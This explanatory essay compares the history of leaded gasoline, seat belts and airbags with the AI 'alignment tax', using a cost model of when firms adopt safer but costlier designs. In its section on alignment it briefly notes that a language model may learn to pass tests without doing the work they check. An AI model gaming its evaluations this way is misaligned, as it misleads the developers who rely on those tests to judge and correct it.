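# How safer but costlier technologies were adopted under competition, and what this implies for AI alignment

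## The question, and how to write down a firm's choice

A safer but costlier technology makes accidents rarer or less harmful than a competing design does, but costs more to build, buy or run. Examples include the air brake, when brakemen still stopped American freight trains by hand, and the double hull, when most oil tankers had a single hull. Such designs often existed for years before most firms used them. Some then prevailed because buyers wanted them, insurers or laws favored them, or rival producers stood to profit from them. Others lost for decades to cheaper designs that did more damage.

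Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice, since some methods for making an AI system safer also make it more expensive, slower or less capable. People who want to judge whether firms will adopt such a method, or to get firms to adopt it, can learn from the older cases. To do so, they need a common way to write down what a firm gains and loses in each case.

### What the safer design costs

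The *cost premium* is whatever the safer design costs beyond its cheaper rival. Money is the plainest form: more steel in a hull, more parts in a car. A safer design may also perform worse. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a self-driving car that its maker holds to a lower speed. Or it may simply arrive later, because testing takes time, and the first company to market can secure scarce staff and data and win customers who then find it troublesome to switch. (They concede that latecomers often do better than pioneers, partly by building on the leader's research. Where that is so, delay is cheap.)

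All of this can be expressed as one figure per unit sold. Suppose extra testing delays a product by three months, the delay reduces the firm's profit by $30 million, and the firm expects to sell 100,000 units. The delay then costs $300 a unit, the same as adding a $300 part. Lost performance can be converted in a similar way, using the discount customers demand for a weaker product or the cost of restoring its performance.

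### Alignment and the alignment tax

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers do not write the behaviour of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, line by line. They first train it on a large amount of text until it can continue almost any passage. This gives the model most of its ability but does not make it try to help its user, so alignment takes separate work. Developers train the model further on examples and on people's judgments of its answers. Even then, it may learn to pass tests without doing the work they are meant to check.

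The *alignment tax* is the extra cost of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one with the same use. According to Wiktionary, the first recorded use of the term was in an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher. Christiano saw a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is as competent as possible. The tax was the cost "that I incur if I insist on alignment". Researchers who train language models have often used the term more narrowly, for the ability a model loses in alignment training.

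The wider sense fits the historical cases better. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, writing about his alignment work at OpenAI, separates lost performance, the effort and expense of development, and delay before release. A tanker owner or a carmaker would recognise all three forms of premium. He also suggests measuring lost performance in money by counting the extra computing that the aligned system needs to match the unaligned system's performance. If it has to attempt every task twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%.

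Informed estimates of how large a tax the world could bear rest mostly on judgment. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano guessed that society has a good chance of handling a 10% efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems and is pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold one. Leike suspects that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who reach a model over the internet can easily switch to a rival. The two guesses are compatible because Christiano was counting on some coordination, whether informal or through regulation, while Leike was describing a market in which nobody enforces a common standard.

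Yudkowsky was concerned about delay. His entry *aligning adds time* proposes that a careful project will need at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less, than one that cuts every corner but has the same ideas and similar computing power. He argues largely by analogy with other demanding engineering, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch.

This is why the history matters for AI. It includes cases where the premium, the harm and the outcome are all on record, and where we can see what made firms pay the premium. We cannot use it to work out the size of the alignment tax.

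### When a firm adopts unprompted

A firm adopts the safer design of its own accord when

r × H × s + v + g ≥ c

where

- r is the cut in the probability of an accident, per unit over its working life;
- H is the *external harm* that an accident does, meaning damage that falls on people who are neither the maker nor the buyer;
- s is the share of that harm for which the firm must pay;
- v is what buyers add to the price for safety;
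- g is any gain in operation, such as fewer stoppages;
- c is the cost premium.

Lost performance belongs in c. Anyone who also enters it as a negative g counts it twice.

In an invented example, c = $300, r = 1 in 10,000, H = $5 million, s = 10%, v = $100 and g = 0. On average the device spares outsiders $500 of harm per unit ($5 million divided by 10,000), which is more than it costs. But the firm would have paid for only a tenth of that harm, so it saves $50. Buyers add $100, which brings the firm's gain to $150, less than the $300 it would spend, so it declines. Its managers need not be callous or badly informed to make this choice.

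*Liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, raises s. All else equal, the firm adopts once it must pay for 40% of the harm, since it then saves $200 and collects $100. But if the firm and its insurer together can pay only $1 million, making the firm liable for the whole $5 million gives it an expected saving of only $100 a unit, and it still declines. Askell and colleagues see the same difficulty in AI, where the harm from a major disaster could exceed what any company or insurer can cover. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic has told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nobody could pay damages on that scale. In the economic model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), investment does not correct for this either, because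 each investor in AI capacity takes the common risk as given and ignores what he adds to it.

Buyers could also change the firm's decision if v rose from $100 to $250. They pay most readily for safety that protects them, so v can matter a good deal for a seat belt but very little for a hull that protects someone else's coast. They must also be able to recognise a safer product. Askell and colleagues point out that consumers cannot directly evaluate the safety of aviation software and will have similar trouble with complex AI models. Waiting for accidents to show which products are safer is a poor substitute when an accident may be irreversible. Selling to businesses need not solve the problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), which models everyday errors but not catastrophes, finds that the supplier of a language model may underinvest in safety because the firms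 that use it do not pay for the full benefit.

Cheaper production would have to bring c down to $150. Higher volume often helps through *increasing returns*, the tendency of a technology to get better or cheaper as more people use it. But increasing returns favour the design that already has the most users, which early on is usually the cheaper, less safe one. In the extreme case, called *lock-in*, an early lead keeps one design dominant even if another might have been better. The value of c for a device therefore depends on when it is measured and how many firms have already adopted the device.

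Engineers can redesign the device so that it also brings the firm an operating gain. A gain of $150 a unit would be enough for the firm to adopt it, even if the law and the buyers stayed the same. Something similar has happened in AI. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, an early model with alignment training, to models of similar size without that training, because those were hard to use. A redesign could also make the device more effective. If it prevented four accidents per 10,000 units instead of one, the firm's saving on liability would rise from $50 to $200 a unit, and the firm would adopt the device.

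Several changes can together cover the cost of the safer technology even if none would be enough alone. If the firm's share of the harm rises from 10% to 20%, buyers offer $150, and the premium falls to $250, the firm gains $250, which just covers the premium.

Because r, H and s multiply, their product is near zero if any one of them is. A firm that believes the accident cannot happen sets r to zero, so heavier liability won't change its choice, at least until the first accident. The firm relies on its own estimates of r and H, which may be wrong or self-serving. Askell and colleagues worry about overconfidence among AI companies for this reason, since the failures of neural networks (the software structures inside most modern AI) are hard to predict even for the people who build them. By contrast, v and g are added, so a device that saves its owner money can spread even where nobody admits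 the hazard.

### When every rival must comply

The firm's position is difficult because it has so far been deciding alone. To keep its profit per unit, it would have to raise its price by $250, which is the $300 premium less the $50 it saves on liability. Buyers value the device at $100, so the product would be $150 worse value to them than a competing one without it, and many would switch. The firm could instead raise the price by only $100 and earn $150 less on every unit.

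A firm that already fits the device is tempted instead to remove it and undercut the others. If several firms reason this way, the result is a *race to the bottom*, in which rivals each cut safety because the one that pays for it falls behind. Askell and colleagues describe the AI version as a contest over speed, in which a company that spends less on safety gets ahead of its rivals and so gives them a reason to cut their own spending. Drug companies also profit from being early, but they do not all behave like this. Askell and colleagues attribute the difference to regulation, liability and market forces, which have kept safety in that industry above a minimum level.

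A *mandate*, a legal requirement to fit or use a given safety device or design, raises every seller's costs by the same $250, and in a competitive market the price rises by about as much. The firm's profit per unit therefore stays about the same. Buyers are $150 worse off per unit, while outsiders avoid $450 of uncompensated harm. Some buyers may stop buying the product, so the industry may shrink a little, but no firm loses a sale to a rival because it complied. A company that would refuse to add the device on its own can therefore accept a law that requires it of everyone.

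*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), opens with a case of this kind. Professional hockey players went without helmets. Some thought this was foolish, but many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One told *Newsweek* that if the league required helmets, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind."

But in hockey, unlike in most industries, the player who goes without a helmet is the one who gets hurt, so he has his own reason to want the rule. Firms whose accidents injure outsiders may be content with a race to the bottom. We should expect them to accept a shared rule more readily than they campaign for one, unless it would hurt their competitors more than themselves.

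It also matters how many rivals the rule covers. Schelling contrasts whalers who want to limit the catch with those who want a lighthouse. The lighthouse needs only enough contributors to share its cost. But if enough outsiders hunt without limit, whalers who limit their catch gain nothing from doing so, however many of them there are. A safety rule is closer to the catch limit when producers it doesn't cover, in another country or an exempt class, can serve the same customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, reads Anthropic as reasoning similarly. On this reading, it is willing to host embedded evaluators on its own, but will do the rest of what it calls "pacing the frontier" only if the whole industry does.

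Lawmakers have other choices besides coverage. They can write a *performance standard*, which sets the required result and lets each firm choose its method, so a firm that finds a cheaper method keeps the saving. They can allow a *phase-in*, a period before everyone must comply, which gives suppliers time to expand but lets accidents continue in the meantime. They must also decide whether a rule applies to equipment already in service. Adding a safety device to old equipment, a *retrofit*, usually costs more than building it into new equipment, but a rule that covers only new equipment gives owners a reason to keep the old equipment running.

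The time between a working design and a binding rule has ranged from zero to most of a century. It was zero for aircraft certification because the law itself created certification. In the table, a design counts as available from its first patent, sale or practical use. The requirements are American unless marked otherwise.

| Safer device or design | Rival design | Available | Required | Who bore the harm |
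|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline without lead | Leaded gasoline | By 1921 (alcohol blends) | 1996 | Workers and the public, above all children |
| Lap-and-shoulder belt | Lap belt or none | 1959 | 1968 | Car occupants |
| Air bag | Belts alone | 1973 | 1997 (all new cars) | Car occupants |
| High-temperature gas-cooled reactor | Water-cooled reactor | 1967 | Never | People living near plants |
| Factory boiler inspected and built to a code | Boiler without outside checks | 1866 (insurers' inspections) | 1907 (Massachusetts law) | Workers and bystanders |
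| Automatic coupler | Link-and-pin coupler | 1873 | 1900 (law of 1893) | Railroad workers |
| Air brake | Hand brake | 1869 | 1900 (law of 1893) | Railroad workers and passengers |
| Refrigerants without chlorine | CFCs | About 1990 | 1996 (developed countries) | Everyone, through a thinner ozone layer |
| Double-hull tanker | Single-hull tanker | By the 1970s | 1990 (new tankers) | Coastal communities and wildlife |
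| Officially certified aircraft | Uncertified aircraft | 1927 | 1927 (law of 1926) | Passengers, crew and people on the ground |
| Catalytic converter | Untreated exhaust | 1956 | 1975 (through an emission limit) | City residents |
| Flue-gas scrubber | Untreated smoke | 1930s | 1979 (new coal plants, through an emission limit) | People and land downwind |
| Coded lock on a nuclear weapon | Weapon without a lock | About 1960 | 1962 (American weapons in Europe) | Potentially everyone |

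## Proving a hazard when the seller holds the evidence: leaded gasoline

Of the safer designs in the table that American law eventually required, unleaded gasoline took the longest to become mandatory, from at least 1921 until 1996. It cost a few cents more per gallon, but the delay had more to do with evidence than with cost. The companies that sold lead paid for nearly all the research on whether it was harmful, and for decades no public body would restrict it without proof of harm from someone else.

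### A penny's worth of lead

A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air before a spark ignites it. Compressing the mixture more gets more power from the same fuel, but past a certain point part of it ignites by itself and the engine knocks, which can damage it. A fuel's octane rating measures its resistance to knock. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), found that two or three grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline stopped the knock in a test engine. The lead interrupts the chemical reactions that make the mixture ignite by itself. A penny's worth was enough to treat a gallon, according to *ETHYL* (2005) by William Kovarik, a historian who worked through Midgley's files after GM released them in 1991.

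Midgley already knew other ways to stop knock. Two months earlier he had driven to an engineers' meeting in a high-compression car that ran on gasoline with 30% ethyl alcohol. Benzene, a liquid that producers made from coal, also worked. Kovarik (1993), in *The Ethyl Controversy*, gives approximate figures for the fuels of the 1920s and 1930s:

| Fuel | Octane rating | Wholesale cost per gallon |
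|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gasoline | 56 | 10 cents |
| Gasoline with tetraethyl lead | 68 | 13 cents |
| Gasoline with 40% benzene | 68 | 14 cents |
| Gasoline with 10% alcohol | 65 | 11.5 cents |
| Gasoline with 20% alcohol | 75 | 13 cents |

Leaded gasoline cost about 11 cents a gallon to make, since the lead itself added less than a cent. The 13 cents given for it includes the seller's markup, which is why it appears to cost the same as the 20% alcohol blend. The alcohol figures assume that alcohol cost 25 cents a gallon. At the 40 cents some oil companies assumed, the 20% blend would cost 16 cents. Its premium over leaded gasoline was therefore between two and five cents a gallon, and a little less for a weaker blend that only matched lead.

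The markup attracted GM. In March 1923 Midgley wrote to his superior, Charles Kettering, that they could count on at least 20% of the country's gasoline sales, "at three cent gross to us from each gallon sold". Kovarik puts this at $36 million a year in his 2005 article and $60 million in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (1994). The 1994 work uses national sales of about eight billion gallons, and three cents a gallon on 20% of that is $48 million.

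Nobody could expect such a margin on alcohol. Any distiller could make it, and although GM sought patents on particular blends, a rival could mix others. A patent on lead as a fuel additive was much harder to avoid. Frank Howard, a patent attorney who worked with Standard Oil of New Jersey, had already seen that an oil producer with exclusive rights to an antiknock fuel "could absolutely dominate the entire motor fuel market." An oil company that sold a 20% alcohol blend would also give up a fifth of that fuel's volume to distillers. In August 1924 GM and Standard Oil formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the lead additive.

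### What the 1925 inquiry could find

Warnings reached GM before the first sale. In 1922 Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". A laboratory director in the US Public Health Service feared a "serious menace to public health". When the Surgeon General inquired, Midgley, who spent that winter ill with lead poisoning, replied that GM had given the matter serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

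GM then arranged for the federal Bureau of Mines to collect the data, under a contract that let GM review the Bureau's manuscripts "for comment, criticism and approval". Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, refused similar work because he wanted more freedom than GM offered. The Bureau exposed animals to exhaust from leaded gasoline and judged the danger to the public "seemingly remote". Critics at Harvard objected that the Bureau had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust build up as it would in a street.

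By then workers were dying in the plants that made the concentrated additive. Two died at GM's plant in Dayton, Ohio, and eight at a New Jersey plant owned by the chemical company DuPont. In October 1924 five more died at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery, some of them after violent delirium. DuPont's internal history records 17 deaths in all. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline, and Ethyl later suspended sales while the federal government investigated. The companies argued that the concentrate had caused these deaths, which therefore did not show that gasoline containing one part in a thousand of it would hurt motorists. That reasoning was correct, but the companies had no good evidence that the diluted gasoline was harmless either.

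On 20 May 1925 the Public Health Service brought more than 100 people from industry, labor, universities and government to a conference in Washington. The organizers had expected it to last several days and to include people with rival additives, but they decided that substitutes were outside its purpose and closed it after one day. Howard called lead an "apparent gift of God". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, refused to believe that only lead would stop knock. Four months later Howard gave Kettering a private list of three kinds of substitute already on sale, and rated the benzene blends equal or superior to Ethyl.

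Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised Ethyl, promised that if anyone could show "an actual hazard" to the public, the company would stop distributing leaded gasoline "from that moment" (quoted in Kovarik 2003, *ETHYL*). Under this rule, sales could continue until someone else proved a hazard, and Kehoe did not say what would count as proof or who would pay to look for it.

The Surgeon General appointed a committee of outside experts, and the Public Health Service examined 252 men for it. Stippled red blood cells, an early sign of lead's effects, appeared in 46% of the garage workers who handled leaded gasoline and 24% of those who did not. Among drivers, the figure was 12% in both groups. None of the 134 drivers and garage workers who used leaded gasoline had outright lead poisoning. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds for prohibiting the use of Ethyl gasoline". It added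 that wider use might prove more hazardous and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The government did not continue the investigation, and Ethyl went back on sale that spring.

The result was weaker than it sounded. Finding no cases among 134 people means the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number examined). Leaded gasoline had been on the market for less than three years, and all the subjects were working men, so the study could not have detected slow damage or damage to children. But the Public Health Service had no legal power to ban the additive, and the committee would have needed striking evidence of immediate harm to recommend an unprecedented step.

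### Whether the country needed lead

Kovarik argues that workable alternatives existed and that GM knew it. Other historians have thought lead indispensable. David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, though highly critical of the industry, wrote that lead "allowed for the development of the automobile essentially as we know it today". According to a 1986 textbook on lead toxicology, nobody had yet found a cost-effective replacement. Kovarik had written books on alcohol fuel before he took up this history, and by his own account the industries concerned called his interpretation "distorted", but he relies heavily on the companies' own letters.

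The engineers' best objection to alcohol and benzene was limited supply. In 1921 the United States produced about 100 million gallons of industrial alcohol and used 8.3 billion gallons of gasoline. A 20% alcohol blend for every car would have taken roughly 17 times the alcohol produced that year. T. A. Boyd, a chemist on Midgley's team, calculated that all the coal mined in the country in 1920 could yield only 900 million gallons of benzene. Prohibition made alcohol hard to get even for GM's laboratory. Hamilton also warned against benzene on health grounds in 1922, and scientists later found that it causes cancer.

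These objections are weaker against the business Midgley was actually planning. To blend 20% alcohol into a fifth of the country's gasoline, distillers would have needed to make about 330 million gallons of alcohol, three times their 1921 output. They later added more than 600 million gallons of capacity during the Second World War. France required alcohol in most of its gasoline from 1923, and drivers in about two dozen industrial nations used blends.

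But many of those countries supported alcohol with mandates or tax relief, which suggests that it struggled to compete on price alone. In the American Midwest in the late 1930s, an alcohol blend called Agrol sold for the same price as leaded gasoline but cost dealers a penny more to handle. Dealers soon went back to promoting their old brands. The competition was also unfair, because Ethyl would not license wholesalers who cut prices or put alcohol in their other fuels. It had to abandon this policy after losing an antitrust case in the Supreme Court in 1940.

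Better refining was probably the strongest alternative. In this period it added 20 to 30 octane points to gasoline, while the usual dose of lead added about nine. In 1960 Boyd and Howard themselves agreed that refining had done most to improve fuel. No single substitute could have replaced lead across the country in 1925. But given a few years' notice of a ban, refiners could probably have managed with better refining and some alcohol, and drivers would have paid slightly more or waited longer for powerful engines. Midgley's 1925 statement that lead was "the only material available" was false, and his own published work contradicted it.

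### Forty years of one laboratory's evidence

Kehoe became Ethyl's medical director and ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, where the lead industry began paying for his research in 1925. He taught that people had always absorbed lead and that the body could cope with it. Lead did no harm below a certain threshold, he said, and the public was far below it. He gave volunteers measured doses of lead, sometimes for years, and put the threshold at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood in adults and 60 in children, the levels at which a doctor would notice symptoms. Anyone who suspected a subtler injury had to prove it, and few researchers had the money to try. A Public Health Service official later called it "extremely unusual" for one small group to do all the research in a field.

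Sellers of other fuels could not warn motorists about lead either. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticizing leaded gasoline, on the grounds that it was "entirely safe". A refiner who wanted to charge more for unleaded fuel could not justify the higher price by telling buyers that leaded gasoline was dangerous.

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He was measuring lead in meteorites to find the age of the Earth when he discovered that lead from the air, clothing and hair was contaminating his samples. After learning to keep it out, he saw that earlier researchers had mistaken modern pollution for the natural level. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural level of lead.

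Patterson's finding undermined the basis of Kehoe's reasoning, because the "normal" people in his comparisons had been breathing and eating industrial lead too. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper before publication, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but thought the journal should print it so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job. Other funders supported him, and his later work on ice cores and ocean sediments confirmed the result. He had shown that nearly everyone was exposed, but not yet that the exposure made them ill.

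### From proof of harm to proof of risk

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The EPA first required many filling stations to offer unleaded gasoline, because lead ruins catalytic converters. In November 1973 it ordered a separate cut in lead on health grounds, from about two grams per gallon to half a gram over five years. Ethyl, DuPont and others sued.

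They won the first ruling. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington held that the EPA must show that car exhaust adds a measurable amount of lead to the body and that the added lead causes a significant health hazard, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). Hardly any evidence could have met that test, since people also take in lead from food, dust and old paint, and lead from all these sources mixes in the blood.

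In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reversed the decision by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that endangering people means threatening them with harm, so the EPA could act before anyone had proved an injury. The court would not "demand rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where such proof might be impossible to obtain. Researchers could find no unexposed group for comparison and could not ethically poison people to measure the effect. The harm also did not have to be probable, because danger depends on severity as well as likelihood. The majority also let the EPA count all sources of lead together. If food and air each put 30 micrograms into the blood, neither might be dangerous alone, but the total of 60 would be. The EPA still had to give a rational account of its evidence and could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

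The strongest evidence about children came later. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, looked for harm below Kehoe's threshold. Blood tests mainly show recent exposure, but baby teeth store lead for years, so he collected them from more than 2,000 young schoolchildren in two Massachusetts towns. In 1979 he compared the 58 children with the most lead in their teeth with 100 who had the least. None had symptoms of lead poisoning, but the high-lead group scored about four points lower on IQ tests after he allowed for family background. In the larger group, teachers more often described children with more lead as distractible.

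Critics said he had left too many children out of the comparison and had not fully allowed for differences in age and upbringing. In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused him of manipulating his data. A misconduct complaint followed in 1991, and Kovarik traces the idea for it to a law firm that represented Ethyl. Investigators found errors in the paper but no misconduct. The scientific objection was reasonable, since a single comparison cannot fully separate the effects of lead from those of the other disadvantages of a poor home. Later researchers dealt with it by following children from infancy. In 2005 a team pooled seven such studies, covering 1,333 children, and found that IQ fell as blood lead rose, even at levels far below Kehoe's threshold.

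The cuts also produced evidence that leaded gasoline raised blood lead. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in gasoline fell by half, and average blood lead fell by 37%. Food canners were giving up lead solder in the same years, so gasoline does not explain all of the drop, but blood lead followed gasoline sales closely. In 1981 a White House task force proposed relaxing or ending the limits, but the administration changed course the next year.

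In 1985 the EPA published a cost-benefit analysis of cutting the lead in gasoline to a tenth of a gram per gallon. The agency estimated that refiners would spend about $600 million in 1986 and that the benefits would be about $7.8 billion. About $5.9 billion of that came from lower blood pressure in adults, the newest and least certain estimate. Without it, the benefits were still about three times the cost. Nearly half of the remaining benefits were savings on car maintenance, because lead corroded engines and exhaust systems.

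The cost of removing lead varied widely among refiners. From late 1982 the EPA let them trade rights to use lead. If the limit was 1.1 grams per gallon, a refinery that made a million gallons with 0.9 grams in each could sell the right to use the other 200,000 grams. From 1985 refiners could also save unused rights for use up to the end of 1987. More than half of refineries took part, and the EPA expected saved rights alone to cut their costs by over $200 million. Trading made a fast schedule affordable for old refineries and gave modern ones a reason to remove lead early.

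The limit dropped to half a gram in July 1985 and a tenth of a gram in January 1986. Average blood lead in young American children fell from 16.5 micrograms per deciliter in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996, when the final US ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021.

Kovarik cites a 2011 estimate for the United Nations that leaded fuel caused close to 1.1 million deaths and $2.4 trillion in harm a year worldwide. In 2022 the sociologist Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that childhood lead exposure, chiefly from gasoline, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each. Both estimates are extrapolated from smaller studies and are best read as orders of magnitude. Even so, the estimated harm far exceeds the extra few cents a gallon for safer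 fuel.

### Settling who must prove what

Anyone who wants a costly safeguard adopted should try to settle the burden of proof before the cheaper product spreads. Each year of sales makes the product harder to withdraw and gives the seller more money to defend it. A workable rule specifies in advance what finding would trigger a restriction, who will judge the evidence and when they will review it again. It should require evidence of a significant risk rather than proof of injury, which may come only after people have been hurt.

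The seller can reasonably be asked to pay for the studies, but it should pay a body that chooses the researchers, sees the raw data and publishes without permission. Government scientists are no guarantee of independence if the seller approves their manuscripts, as GM did at the Bureau of Mines. Several signs suggest that a seller has captured the evidence:

- One laboratory, or several with the same funder, produces nearly all the research.
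- The comparison group has been exposed to the hazard as well.
- Researchers count only severe and obvious harm.
- Officials call for follow-up studies that nobody pays for.
- The seller denies in public that substitutes exist while its engineers test them.

None of these proves that the product is dangerous. They are reasons to pay for an independent study before accepting that it is safe.

A substitute needs the same scrutiny as the product it replaces. Many refiners replaced lead with an additive called MTBE, which reduced smog and was fairly cheap to make. McGarity (2019) recounts in *MTBE* that by the end of the 1990s the additive had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the country.

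## Estimating the cost of a device before it is mass-produced: seat belts and airbags

Unlike the companies that sold lead, carmakers could not dispute that the public was being hurt, since crashes were plainly killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. They argued instead that protective devices cost too much and that buyers did not want them. Before a device is mass-produced, nobody can observe how much it will eventually add to a car's cost, or how much buyers will pay for it once they are used to it. The long fight over airbags was therefore largely over forecasts, many of which we can now compare with what happened.

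### Whether safety sells

Ford built the advertising for its 1956 models around safety. Every car had stronger door latches and a steering wheel less likely to crush the driver's chest, and buyers could pay extra for lap belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and people in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell".

The sales record does not support such a broad conclusion. Chevrolet had already outsold Ford in 1955. The whole market shrank in 1956, and Ford's model-year production fell by about 3% while Chevrolet's fell by about 8%. The commonly cited figure is that only 2% of Ford's buyers paid for the belts, which suggests weak demand for an unfamiliar accessory, but not that talking about safety drove customers away.

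In 1959 Volvo began fitting a better seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, with a single strap that crossed both the lap and the chest. Volvo let other companies use the patent for free. Bohlin later studied 28,000 Swedish accidents and found that unbelted people had died at all speeds, but nobody wearing the belt had died in a crash below 60 miles an hour.

American carmakers made front lap belts standard in 1964, after several states passed laws requiring them. In 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. One of the first, Standard 208, required belts in every new car from January 1968. But in the early 1980s, when nearly every car on the road had belts, only about one driver in seven wore one.

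### Five versions of a rule

Low belt use led the Department of Transportation to consider *passive restraints*, which protect people who do nothing to protect themselves. One was the airbag, which inflates from the steering wheel or dashboard when a sensor detects a crash. The other was the automatic belt, which is fixed to the door and closes around the occupant. The department and Congress adopted five main versions of the requirement:

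| Adopted | Deadline for all new cars | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1973 | The department postponed it |
| 1972 | August 1975 | The department extended it by a year, then suspended it |
| 1977 | Model year 1984 | The department rescinded it in 1981 |
| 1984 | Model year 1990 | It took effect, at first mostly through automatic belts |
| 1991 (by Congress) | September 1997 | It took effect, with airbags as the only option |

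The government adopted three passive-restraint standards before 1984, but none of them lasted until its deadline. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004), a study of airbags for California's air regulator, treats the 1984 standard as the first, and so does Dudley (1998).

The first postponement followed an April 1971 meeting, recorded by Nixon's taping system, in which Ford's chairman, Henry Ford II, and its president, Lee Iacocca, told Richard Nixon that safety rules were raising prices and helping Japanese competitors. The White House then pressed the department for a delay. The 1972 version of the rule gave carmakers two more years and, in the meantime, let them use the ignition interlock, a cheaper device that Ford had proposed.

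For their 1974 models, most carmakers chose an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and many cut the wires. By the end of 1974, Congress had banned any standard that required an interlock and given itself a veto over future passive-restraint rules. In 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, found airbags and automatic belts technically and economically feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist them too. He proposed a trial in up to 500,000 cars. His successor dropped the trial and adopted the 1977 rule.

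That rule let each carmaker choose between airbags and automatic belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the department that writes the standards, had expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 carmakers were planning automatic belts for about 99% of them, most with a buckle that let the owner detach the belt permanently. The new administration, worried about the state of the car industry, rescinded the rule. It reasoned that people would detach the belts, so the rule would save few lives and was not worth its cost of about $1 billion.

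State Farm, a large car insurer, challenged the decision and won in the Supreme Court. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, wrote that if detachable belts were the problem, the logical response was to require airbags, an option the agency had not discussed at all. All nine justices agreed on this point, and five of them also found that the agency had dismissed detachable automatic belts too quickly. An ordinary belt has to be buckled on every trip, whereas an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, so people who only sometimes wore belts might well leave it attached.

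In the partial dissent that Pierce (2026) discusses, Justice William Rehnquist argued that a newly elected administration may reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently. The majority did not dispute that an agency may change its mind, but held that it needs a reasoned explanation to repeal a rule, just as it does to adopt one. The government could therefore no longer drop the requirement without answering the evidence for it, though the ruling itself did not order anyone to install airbags.

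In July 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule that required cars to have either airbags or automatic belts. It covered 10% of each company's cars in model year 1987, then 25%, 40% and, in 1990, 100%. A car with an airbag counted as one and a half cars toward the early targets. Dole chose not to require airbags in every car because she doubted that they were as cost-effective as automatic belts and feared a public backlash.

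She also provided that the rule would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate laws requiring people to wear belts by April 1989. Carmakers, who had once opposed such laws, now campaigned for them to avoid the rule. New York passed the first in 1984. Belt use there rose from about 16% to 57% within months, then fell below half. Nationally, it rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987, and it is now about 91%. Too few states passed laws that met Dole's conditions, so the passive-restraint rule survived as well. The belt laws probably did more good than the rule, and at very little cost, because the belts were already in the cars.

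### A price that depended on the volume

The table shows, in 2002 dollars, estimates that Abeles and colleagues collected of what an airbag system would add to the price of a car. It leaves out an estimate for Jaguar, a very small producer. The estimates do not all cover the same equipment.

| Year | Carmakers | Government | Insurers, suppliers and other outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | $586–1,148 | $258–332 | $241–667 |
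| 1977 | $487–592 | $282 | – |
| 1978–79 | $629–656 | $469 | – |
| 1981 | $1,205–2,039 | $349–611 | $371–2,223 |
| 1982 | $344–1,476 | $200 | $329–1,958 |

Over the whole period, carmakers' estimates averaged $1,032 and everyone else's $474. But the ranges for 1982 overlap almost completely, because the estimates were based on very different production volumes. GM's figure that year was $1,036 if it fitted 400,000 cars, $907 for 750,000 and $344 if nearly every car had the device. Ford's fell from $1,476 for 200,000 cars to $419 for nearly all of them. An association of airbag suppliers gave $1,958 for 10,000 cars and $329 for two million. At the highest volumes, the estimates from GM and Ford, which opposed airbags, were only $15 and $90 above the suppliers'.

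Carmakers could defend their assumption of low production volumes, since the rule also allowed automatic belts. If airbags were expensive, most companies would choose belts, few cars would have airbags, and airbags would stay expensive. Abeles and colleagues point out that an airbags-only rule would have prevented this by guaranteeing the volume needed to make airbags cheap.

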